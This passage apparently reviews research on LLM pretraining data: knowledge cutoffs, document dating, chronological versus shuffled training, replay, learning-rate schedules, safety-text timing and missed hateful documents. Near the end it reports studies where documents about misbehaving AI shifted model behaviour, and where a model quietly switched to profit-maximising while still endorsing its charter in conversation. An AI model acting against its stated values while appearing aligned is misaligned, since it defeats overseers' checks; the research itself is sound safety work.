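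*Dated Data* (2024) found such a lag in several open models. Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better) on them. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff.

The RedPajama models trained on a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls. Deduplication had missed many copies. In C4, for example, two documents that differed only in white space both survived. Another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies from other sites.

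The models trained on the Pile were the exception. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The Pile's developers had deliberately included that copy three times, and a version trained on deduplicated data had an earlier and less distinct cutoff. Repeating the newest version of a source can therefore shift a model's effective cutoff, at least as measured by the wording of Wikipedia pages.

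### Checking a document's date

A date field can record when a page was written, last edited or crawled. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used models trained on separate crawl years. They warn that a crawl year shows when pages were collected, not when the facts in them arose.

Even careful datasets differ in which date they use. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, 2026) used a collection of scientific preprints that dates each paper by its last update, so a 2008 paper revised in 2015 counts as 2015. They looked up the month of each update in a second source and accepted it only if the two sources agreed on the year, which left 94.3% of the papers. They had to exclude the second version of Nemotron, a web corpus, because it has no date field.

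A developer can estimate the date of an ordinary web page from two limits. The text was written after the latest event it describes as past, and no later than the first snapshot that contains the same text. The table applies these limits to four invented pages.

| Page | Recorded date | Latest past event in the text | First snapshot with this text | Likely date of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court report | 14 March 2019 | Verdict, 13 March 2019 | April 2019 | As recorded |
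| A football club's staff page | 2 June 2016 | Appointment, July 2023 | September 2023 | July to September 2023; the recorded date belongs to an older version |
| A scanned book | 5 May 2011 | An 1893 election | June 2011 | Probably the 1890s; the recorded date is that of the scan |
| A blog post | None | A 2014 storm | January 2017 | 2014 to January 2017 |

The software should compare fingerprints of the text rather than web addresses, because the staff page has had the same address since 2016. It also has to ignore future dates, such as the year in a climate target for 2050.

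A page may first appear in a crawl years after it was written. In 2017, Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct sites doubled in one web corpus that year and tripled in two others. Many pages that first appear in 2017 may therefore be much older.

Deduplication can also remove evidence of when a document first appeared, or remove its updated version. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) removed near-copies within each monthly snapshot but not between months, because a page with one changed fact looks almost identical to its earlier version. A developer who removes near-copies across snapshots should record each document's first appearance beforehand and keep the latest version, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

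#### Models that must not know the future

Date errors matter most to researchers who test forecasts on past events. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a model for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text from that year or earlier. Strict dating left them with only 7 billion tokens from before 2000 and 65 billion from the years since.

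*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes how a wrong timestamp on a scanned document can expose a model to facts from after its cutoff date. For the fine-tuning data, they had GPT-4.1 look for any person, product or event that became known only after 1999, and they kept an example only if GPT-4.1 was fully confident that it contained none. A developer could use a similar prompt to find the latest event mentioned in a web page.

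They then asked each yearly model to complete sentences about American presidents and major events. Within their period, the models got 67 of 83 answers right on presidents and 76 of 80 on events, but they got none right on later presidents or events. This rules out widespread leakage, but a few misdated documents could easily go unnoticed, since the models got 16 answers wrong even on presidents within their period.

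### The Kyutai study: chronological against shuffled training

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) at the research lab Kyutai tested whether the order of the snapshots could reduce the lag. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on Common Crawl snapshots in shuffled order. They trained the other on snapshots in chronological order, with about 315 billion tokens per year, and saved a version after each year from 2018 to 2025. To compare finished models, they gave each saved version its own final 30,000 steps with a falling learning rate (a cooldown).

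#### The dated questions

The team built the KairosQA test from Wikidata. They started with 17 million facts and kept those that had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, such as the head coach of a sports team. They then selected the fifth of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, so that wrong answers would be less likely to result from a subject's absence from the model's training data. This left 7,167 questions, and the team can insert any year into each.

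In the multiple-choice version, a model ranks about four possible answers by probability. Most of the wrong options are correct answers for neighbouring years, so a model that has learned the names of all of a club's coaches but not their dates will do little better than chance. In the other version, the model generates its own answer.

The questions cover a narrow range of knowledge. Of those with an answer for 2024, 38% are about sports team membership, 22% about awards and 15% about head coaches. The questions don't test knowledge of current tax rules or medical guidelines.

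#### Results

The shuffled model's accuracy peaked for 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance for 2024, although its data included snapshots from that year. Versions saved at different points in training had nearly the same pattern across years, so more training on the same mixture didn't help. Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and other open models also did worse on recent years. Larger models scored higher overall, but their accuracy fell in the same way for recent years.

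The coach example reproduces the peak at 2020, the first year of the shuffled model's snapshots, but not the peak at 2015. Fabre and colleagues also suspect repetition, though they didn't count how often each fact occurred.

Each chronological model did best on the year just before its last snapshots. This also fits the coach example, because the newest facts are the most common within a snapshot and later training steps have more influence on the model. With this run's settings, AdamW averages over about 40,000 steps, or roughly half a year of snapshots.

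The final chronological model was therefore weaker on older facts than on recent ones. The team tried to correct this by averaging the parameters of the yearly models. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in per cent; guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final chronological model | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
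| Average weighted towards recent models | 32.3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| Equal average | 29.7 | 26.9 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 23.7 |

Averaging made the model worse for every year. A cooldown on equal parts of 2025 text and educational text from 2020 slightly improved multiple-choice answers about older facts but reduced accuracy for 2021 to 2025.

The best figure in the table is still under 39%, so "up to date" is only a relative description. When the final model wrote its own answers to questions about 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 for the least popular half.

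Training on data in chronological order didn't reduce general ability. On OLMES, a collection of standard tests, the model trained on shuffled data scored higher for the first half of training, but the chronological model caught up in the final third.

#### Different years in the two runs

The comparison is confounded by the dates of the training data. The team had trained the shuffled model before this project began, on snapshots from 2020 to 2024, while the chronological run covered 2018 to 2025. The final chronological model was therefore trained on an extra year of snapshots that could contain facts about 2024. In the coach example, adding a 2025 snapshot would raise the number of copies of pages written in 2024 from 100 to 180.

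Fabre and colleagues argue that the 2018 and 2019 snapshots gave the chronological model no advantage because they are of lower quality. This doesn't address the extra year at the end of that model's data. The chronological model saved after 2024 gives a fairer comparison, since neither it nor the shuffled model had seen 2025 snapshots. Its best year was 2023, when the shuffled model's accuracy was already falling. The shuffled model had also seen more text per year, about 500 billion tokens if the years had equal shares. Order is therefore probably the main cause of the difference, but a clean test would shuffle exactly the same snapshots.

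Another experiment explains why the chronological model was slow to catch up. When the team gave the 2021 model a cooldown on 2024 data instead of 2021 data, its OLMES score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%, which suggests that later snapshots contain better text. OLMES measures general ability, so the result doesn't show whether a cooldown on recent data teaches a model recent facts.

### How the web changes, and how much old text to keep

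The style and topics of web text change over time, as well as the facts in it. Thomas and colleagues compared crawl years from 2013 onward in three filtered web corpora. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and their topics and grammar moved steadily away from those of 2013. By one measure of meaning, the change over time within a single corpus was about as large as the difference between two corpora in 2013. Some of the change, such as that in 2017, came from the crawler, and AI-written text may have accelerated the change after 2022.

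To see whether this affects models, they trained a model with 411 million parameters on each year and tested it on every other year. If *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss on text from year *t* after training on year *s*, the cost of the mismatch is

Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

This drop in performance grew with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger for models trained on older data and tested on newer data than for the reverse. Developers always face the larger drop, because people use a model after its training ends.

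One possible way to keep a model's knowledge current is to discard old text. Thomas and colleagues compared training on all web text up to a given year with training on only the last five years, then measured perplexity on text from the following year. The five-year window usually gave lower perplexity on web pages and medical abstracts, but neither choice had a clear advantage on scientific preprints. They recommend sampling older text less often rather than removing it.

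A developer can also choose between options by comparing their perplexity on the latest year of text from the target field. The option with the lower perplexity was also the better one for the following year in 97% of cases. For web pages, a test on five-year-old text was right only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

### Updating a model month by month

Retraining from scratch whenever the web changes takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues instead trained models on one Common Crawl snapshot from May 2013 and then updated them with each of the next 113, up to July 2024. To limit forgetting, they used replay, which mixes older text into each update. If a share α of the update for month *t* comes from that month, each of the *t* − 1 earlier months supplies (1 − α)/(*t* − 1).

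The table shows the difference in loss between models with 3 billion parameters and a model trained on all the months at once. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.01 means a perplexity about 1% higher.

| Text in each update | Older web pages | Current web pages | Current PyTorch manuals | Current mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New month only | 0.082 | −0.011 | −0.002 | 0.030 |
| Half new, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.032 | −0.008 |
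| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.119 | −0.025 |

Replay, which mixes older data into each update, prevented most of the forgetting of older web pages. It also helped with mathematics, where old answers stay correct, but it made the model worse at predicting the manuals for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library released in 2016. Using equal amounts of data from every month worked poorly as the months added up, because the newest month supplied under 1% of the data in the last update.

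The updated model roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation, when half of its training data was replayed older data and its peak learning rate fell from one update to the next. The retrained models still did better on some tests, including the manuals for NumPy, an older programming library.

Li and colleagues' replay worked much better than the Kyutai team's, but the experiments differ in several ways. Li and colleagues replayed text from every earlier month throughout the run and mostly measured how well the model predicted text. The Kyutai team replayed text from one year at the very end and tested the model on facts that change from year to year.

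### Choosing between order, weight, date labels and retrieval

Training on documents in chronological order suits a developer who cares most about the present and can accept weaker knowledge of the past. It may also make later corrections faster. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies of people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on each person's records in date order needed 27–58% fewer steps to learn a new fact than models trained on shuffled records.

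Giving recent text extra weight is easier in an ordinary shuffled run, but it depends on accurate dates. In the coach example, pages written in 2024 would need about 3.4 times the weight of pages from 2020 to appear equally often. Doubling the weight of the whole 2024 snapshot would do much less, because most of its pages are older. There would still be 377 copies of the 2020 pages and only 200 of the 2024 pages.

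Date labels, such as "In 2010," at the start of a record, let a model keep both the old fact and the new one. Zhao and Zhu found that they work only if records from different years are mixed. Let *V* be the fact to predict, *Y* the year, and *I* the person and the kind of detail. The most that knowing the year can reduce the loss is

lowest loss without *Y* − lowest loss with *Y* = MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*)

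The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the fact. If a person's neighbouring records all name the same employer, this quantity is zero and the label doesn't improve the model's predictions. If half name one employer and half another, and the year determines which, it is ln 2, or 0.69. Zhao and Zhu's models trained on shuffled records with labels could answer questions about any year, whereas their chronologically trained models could mainly answer questions about the latest records, even with labels.

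They shuffled the labelled records up to 2020 and put each person's later records in date order, which gave them the benefits of both. The resulting model answered questions about the past and the present accurately, and it needed 16–44% fewer steps per update than a fully shuffled one. It had only 110 million parameters and was trained on very regular sentences, so the result needs repeating on web text, where many labels would be wrong.

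With retrieval, software searches for relevant documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the prompt. It is the only one of the four options that can supply facts from after training ended. None of these studies tested it, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information in a prompt that they had never learned in training. For facts that change every week, such as prices or team line-ups, retrieval makes more sense than retraining. It still needs reliable dates, because a search that relies on recorded dates could rank an outdated copy of the club's staff page above the current one if the copy has a newer timestamp.

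## Choosing the data order and the learning-rate schedule together

Developers tend to save their best text for the end of training, so that other text doesn't overwrite what the model learns from it. But they usually also lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the effect of whatever the model sees then. Several teams have measured how much this conflict hurts the model and tried to avoid it. Remedies that give late text more influence also strengthen the effect of any hateful text in it that a filter missed.

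Each batch is a small sample, so its update is partly signal (a change that would improve predictions of most text) and partly noise (quirks of that batch). Lowering the learning rate lets less of the noise into the finished model, but it also slows learning from the signal.

### Constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Most schedules begin with a short warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its peak, η₀. They differ in what happens next:

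- In a constant schedule, the rate stays at the peak.
- In a cosine schedule, it falls along half a cosine wave: η(*t*) = η₀[(1 + α)/2 + ((1 − α)/2) cos(π*t*/*T*)]. Here *T* is the number of steps and α is the final rate as a fraction of the peak.
- In a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, it stays at the peak for most of the run and then falls quickly. One common formula for the fall is η = η₀(1 − √*r*) + η_T√*r*, where *r* is the fraction of the decay period completed and η_T is the final rate.

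In a run as short as the one on the invented corpus, a step's weight in the finished model depends mainly on the learning rate at that step. Ignoring warm-up, the last tenth of the steps has 10% of the total weight under a constant schedule, about 1.6% under a WSD schedule that falls to zero over the last fifth of the run, and 0.16% under a cosine schedule that falls to zero.

### Sorted and shuffled text under each schedule

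Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. Each document had a quality score based on its resemblance to instruction data and popular plain-language explanations. They kept all the documents and used the scores only to order them, from worst to best or from best to worst. They trained other models on the same text in random order.

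At a constant learning rate, the worst-to-best order gave a much lower loss on held-out, high-quality text than random order. Under WSD most of this advantage disappeared, and under cosine random order did better. Lengthening the decay period from none to 37% of the run, or lowering the final rate from the peak of 0.003 to 0.00001, steadily reduced the benefit of sorting until it was negligible.

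The loss comparison favours sorting somewhat, because the held-out text resembled what the sorted models had just seen. The average scores on eight benchmarks are a fairer test:

| Schedule | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| WSD | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.9 | 51.0 |

These differences are small: the best sorted model is 0.4 points ahead of the best shuffled one. Under the cosine schedule, sorting helped slightly even though it raised the loss.

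#### Two remedies

One remedy is to stop the learning-rate decay early. The best final learning rate was about a third of the peak for sorted text, but close to zero for shuffled text.

The other is checkpoint averaging, shown in the last row of the table. The developer keeps the rate constant and averages the parameters of the last few saved versions of the model (checkpoints). This cancels some of the noise without shrinking the updates. Luo and colleagues averaged six checkpoints, adding each one in turn:

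new average = 0.2 × checkpoint + 0.8 × old average

The paper describes this average as favouring later checkpoints, but it gives the oldest checkpoint 33% of the weight and the newest 20%, because the averaging starts from the oldest. An equally weighted average scored almost the same, so the exact weights don't seem to matter much.

By combining a moderate decay with averaging, the team gained 1.64 points over shuffled text with the usual decay.

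#### Sorting and toxic text

Luo and colleagues also tested two-phase training, with ordinary web text followed by a phase that included better text. With averaging, sorting both phases gained 1.2 points over the standard recipe, while sorting only the later phase gained nothing. They suggest that sorting the early phase may help the model forget toxic documents that remained after cleaning.

They did not measure toxicity, and the suggestion works only if toxic text has low quality scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier's two quality filters kept flagged sentences more often than unflagged ones, so sorting by a similar score could move toxic text later in training, especially well-written racist essays.

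### Tests in Index, Kaiyuan and Puro

For the Index models, Li and colleagues first compared schedules without changing the data. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached almost the same final loss with cosine, linear and WSD schedules. They then raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. With WSD, this gave the best benchmark score of the four combinations of schedule and data, 38.10. With cosine, it lowered the score slightly.

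Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs time to adapt to a new mixture and that the cosine schedule left too little learning rate for this. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, since if both schedules end at a tenth of the peak, the last tenth of training gets two to three times as large a share of the total weight under WSD as under cosine.

Text used during learning-rate decay can still have a large effect. In another Index experiment, two models started from the same checkpoint and trained for 50,000 steps while the rate fell. Adding 7% instruction data to one model's training mix raised its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 43.8% to 51.2%. The instruction data probably resembled the test questions in format, so the gain may overstate what the model learned.

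A Tsinghua University group, including several researchers from the 1.5-billion-parameter study, used that study's remedies in two open models. For Kaiyuan-2B, Luo and colleagues combined sorted text in the last three training phases with a moderate learning-rate decay and checkpoint averaging. The model did well for its size, but its scores reflect the whole recipe and don't isolate the effect of the data order.

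The Kaiyuan team also trained small models on text from different parts of the quality ranking. Higher-scoring text improved results on some tests but lowered them on two tests of everyday reasoning. Whether it helps to put the highest-scoring text last therefore depends on what the score measures.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, compared three versions of the second phase of training, which used 960 billion tokens:

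| Order of text | End of the schedule | Cost-efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Decay | 1.00 |
| Mostly worst to best | Decay | 1.65 |
| Mostly worst to best | Constant rate, then an average of six checkpoints | 2.40 |

A cost-efficiency of 2.40 means that training on shuffled text would need 2.4 times as much compute to reach the same benchmark score. The team estimated this figure from a fitted curve rather than measuring it directly. They also didn't train on shuffled text with averaging, so some of the gain could come from averaging alone. The earlier study makes this less likely, because its shuffled runs with averaging weren't competitive with the best ordinary decay.

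The advantage over shuffled text persisted after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and mixed instructions. The Puro team trained many of the weight matrices with a different optimiser, MuonH, so the AdamW weights can't be used to predict where this model retained its data best.

### When to start the decay

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the conflict more directly, in over 250 runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then trained on another 21 billion, part of it mathematics. The amount of mathematics was the same in every run being compared. If mathematics makes up a share α of the extra training, and a share γ of each batch once it enters, it must enter after a fraction

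1 − α/γ

of the steps. With α at 10%, batches of pure mathematics start 90% of the way through, while batches that are half mathematics start at 80%.

When the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, mixing mathematics with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than leaving all the mathematics until the end. When the rate was constant, mixing gave a higher loss. Mixing probably did better under the falling rate at least partly because the model started training on mathematics earlier, while the rate was still high.

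The best schedule kept the learning rate high after mathematics data was added and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the decay length, the best decay covered the last 10–40% of the period containing mathematics. It beat both a constant rate and a decay that started as soon as the mathematics was added.

#### Changing the batch size instead

A developer can also change the batch size. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analysed a simplified model in which the remaining error at time *t* is roughly proportional to

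*t*^−*s* + η ∫ *K*(*t* − *u*) σ²(*u*)/*b*(*u*) d*u*

The first term shrinks as training goes on, at a speed set by *s*. The integral adds up the noise from each earlier time *u*. In it, σ² is the noise in the data, *b* is the batch size and *K* makes old noise fade. Cleaner text adds less noise, so the developer can use smaller batches and get more updates from the same text. If the cleaner text has a quarter of the noise, a batch a quarter of the size gives four times as many updates with the same noise in each.

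Zhu and colleagues reduce the batch size when the good text enters, keep it low for a while and raise it again at the end. On a 15-billion-parameter model, this improved the average benchmark score by 1.7 points over a WSD schedule and by 3.0 points over a cosine schedule.

### Replaying general text

Replay can limit forgetting, and Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing ordinary web text into a specialised late stage can also improve the specialised skill. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, using 4 million distinct tokens of mathematics, code or instructions as the target data. The replayed text came from web pages the models had not seen before.

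In mid-training, the right amount of replay had the same effect as using 1.5 to 2.1 times as much target data. The learning-rate schedule mattered far more. For mathematics, decaying the rate only over the last 10% of training, instead of over the whole run, had the same effect as using 28 times as much data.

Replay helped most when the target text was absent from earlier training. With code, for example, replay no longer helped once three quarters of the target text had moved to the first stage. Adding replay also meant starting the target stage earlier, while the learning rate was higher, so part of the benefit may come from timing. That would fit the finding that the same kind of mixing hurts at a constant learning rate.

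*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes replay, or mixing in pretraining data, as the most effective remedy for forgetting, but notes that the share needed is unclear. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used equal amounts of general and specialised text in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

### When to introduce safety text

The experiments so far concern useful skills. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of the rewrites, refusals and warning tags that Maini and colleagues developed. Its models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens. Each model started on text rated safe, and the interventions began immediately, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or never.

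| | From the start | After 20% | After 60% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the run with interventions | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Average on seven capability tests | 37.2% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 12.7% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests right after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text complied with the most. After further training on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. The best starting point is uncertain because the paper recommends 20–60% in its abstract but 0–20% in one caption.

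Starting from the beginning of the run worked best when the software used the warning tags to discard risky continuations, probably because the model then had the whole run to learn what the tags mean.

Under ordinary generation, models that started early, at 0% or 20%, complied with slightly more harmless requests. With the tag-based search, early starts caused slightly more unnecessary refusals but also a higher share of helpful answers among the remaining responses.

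Capability scores are also higher with an early start, mostly due to TriviaQA. This may be because the rewrites preserve information from harmful pages that the safe-only text leaves out.

The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because an earlier start also means more safety text. Sam and colleagues reply that quantity can't be the whole explanation, since more safety text did not consistently make the models safer. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of safety text and change only its position.

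#### Adding alignment text late

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to such a test. The team added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training of 6.9-billion-parameter models, either throughout, only in mid-training, or only in the final 1% of training. Before post-training, documents added later had changed the model's behaviour more. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the final 1%, which used about a tenth as many of these documents.

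Documents about badly behaved AI systems also had a larger effect when they came late in training. Spreading them throughout training left the post-trained model slightly better behaved than an ordinary one, but adding them late could make it worse even after post-training. This is a reason to worry about hateful text late in training, although these documents were about AI misbehavior rather than hate.

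The effects of text seen late in training can be fragile. Baines and colleagues trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional trading world in which dispatchers follow a charter rather than maximise profit. They then fine-tuned one model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

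Including some late-stage data early in training may help a model retain what it later learns from that data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on web text, then on text about music, then on instructions. Mixing some music text into the first stage made little difference immediately after the music stage, but models trained this way often retained much more of their skill with music text after the instruction stage.

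#### Studies of toxic text

None of these studies varied when hateful text appeared in training. Wang and colleagues probably came closest when they added toxic Reddit documents to the last 4 billion tokens of a small model's pretraining. They compared ways of training on the documents but did not test adding them earlier. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues varied the share of toxic text but not its position. The advice below on where to look for hateful text is therefore an inference from experiments on other kinds of text.

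### A procedure for ordering the data

A developer could put these findings together as follows:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the optimiser, weight decay, batch size, schedule and length of the run | Tested: all of these affect which text the model retains |
| 2. Estimate where retention is highest, using the AdamW weights and the predicted re-evaluation curve | Tested on general text and code; inference for hateful text |
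| 3. Put the best text there, and start the decay well after it enters | Tested mainly on mathematics, code and general quality |
| 4. Inspect that stretch most closely for hateful text | Inference |
| 5. Mix in general text, especially if the best text was rare earlier | Tested, but the benefit depends on the schedule |
| 6. Compare the planned order with a shuffled one on small models | Partly inference: the result may not hold for a larger model |

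If step 3 changes the schedule, the developer needs to repeat step 2, because the best position may have moved.

Very small models could give misleading results in step 6. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted 300 billion tokens by measures such as word frequency. The order affected training stability most in models with 14 to 160 million parameters, and the differences were smaller at 410 million. A test model should probably be at least that large. It should also have the same AdamW timescale and tokens per parameter as the planned model, so that retention peaks in about the same place.

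### Where the missed hateful documents end up

The weaker filter from earlier, with a recall of 80%, misses 10,000 hateful documents and leaves about 9.86 million documents, or 2,465 training steps with batches of 4,000. If the developer shuffles the data, each batch contains about four hateful documents. If the hateful documents all fall in the last tenth of the run, each batch there contains about 40, or 1% of the batch.

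They would be unlikely to fall there by chance, but sorting by quality could move many of them that way, because the polite essays that filters miss may have high quality scores. Sorting can also group sources unintentionally. When Elgaar and Amiri sorted text by word frequency, more code came early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late.

The next table estimates the influence of the 10,000 documents under several schedules. These estimates are inferred from learning rates alone. A value of 5,000 means that the documents would have as much weight as 5,000 documents spread evenly through the run.

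| Schedule | Spread evenly | All in the last tenth | All between 70% and 80% of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Falls to zero over the last 4% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,300 |
| Falls to a third of the peak over the last fifth | 10,000 | 4,700 | 11,000 |
| Falls to zero over the last fifth | 10,000 | 1,600 | 11,500 |
| Cosine, falls to zero | 10,000 | 160 | 3,000 |

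A schedule that gives little weight to the best text late in training also gives little weight to the hateful text around it. If a developer puts the best text in the last tenth of training and starts the decay 60% of the way through that tenth, as in the second row, the hateful documents in that tenth have more than 45 times as much weight as under a cosine schedule.

These figures could be far too low for other runs. In the earlier 100,000-step example, the last tenth has 26% of the weight at a constant learning rate, so the same documents would count as much as 26,000 spread evenly through the run. Many developers also raise the learning rate again for mid-training, as *Alignment Pretraining* did. Such a late stage can have much more influence than the end of a single long decay.

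#### Checking the late stretch

A small sample is enough to detect severe bunching. If all 10,000 documents are in the last tenth of the data, a random sample of 300 documents from that tenth has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If they are spread evenly through the data, the chance is 74%. Reading 300 documents at three minutes each takes 15 hours.

A language-model judge could also screen the whole last tenth of the corpus. At the speed Arnett and colleagues measured, this would take about 34 hours, compared with 340 for the full corpus. If the corpus contains 10,000 hateful documents, a judge that detects 95% of those it screens would find 9,500 if they are all in the last tenth, but only 950 if they are spread evenly. People should check the flagged documents before removing any.

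If the missed hateful documents are spread evenly through training, removing them probably won't change the model measurably. They make up only 0.1% of the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues' lightest filter removed 2.3% of theirs without reducing toxic output. Bunching them in the last tenth of training, where they would be about 1% of the text, is more worrying. *Alignment Pretraining* added documents in about that proportion over roughly the same period, and they clearly changed the model's behaviour. The hateful documents would probably have a smaller effect, because they total about 10 million tokens on many subjects, while the added documents totalled 500 million tokens and were written to match the situations in the test.

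To find out, the developer could train three small models: one with the 10,000 documents spread evenly, one with them in the best-retained stretch, and one without them. All three would then get the same post-training. If the models write equally little hateful text before and after post-training, the developer can order the corpus for quality alone. If the second model writes more, the best-retained stretch needs a stricter filter than the rest of the corpus.
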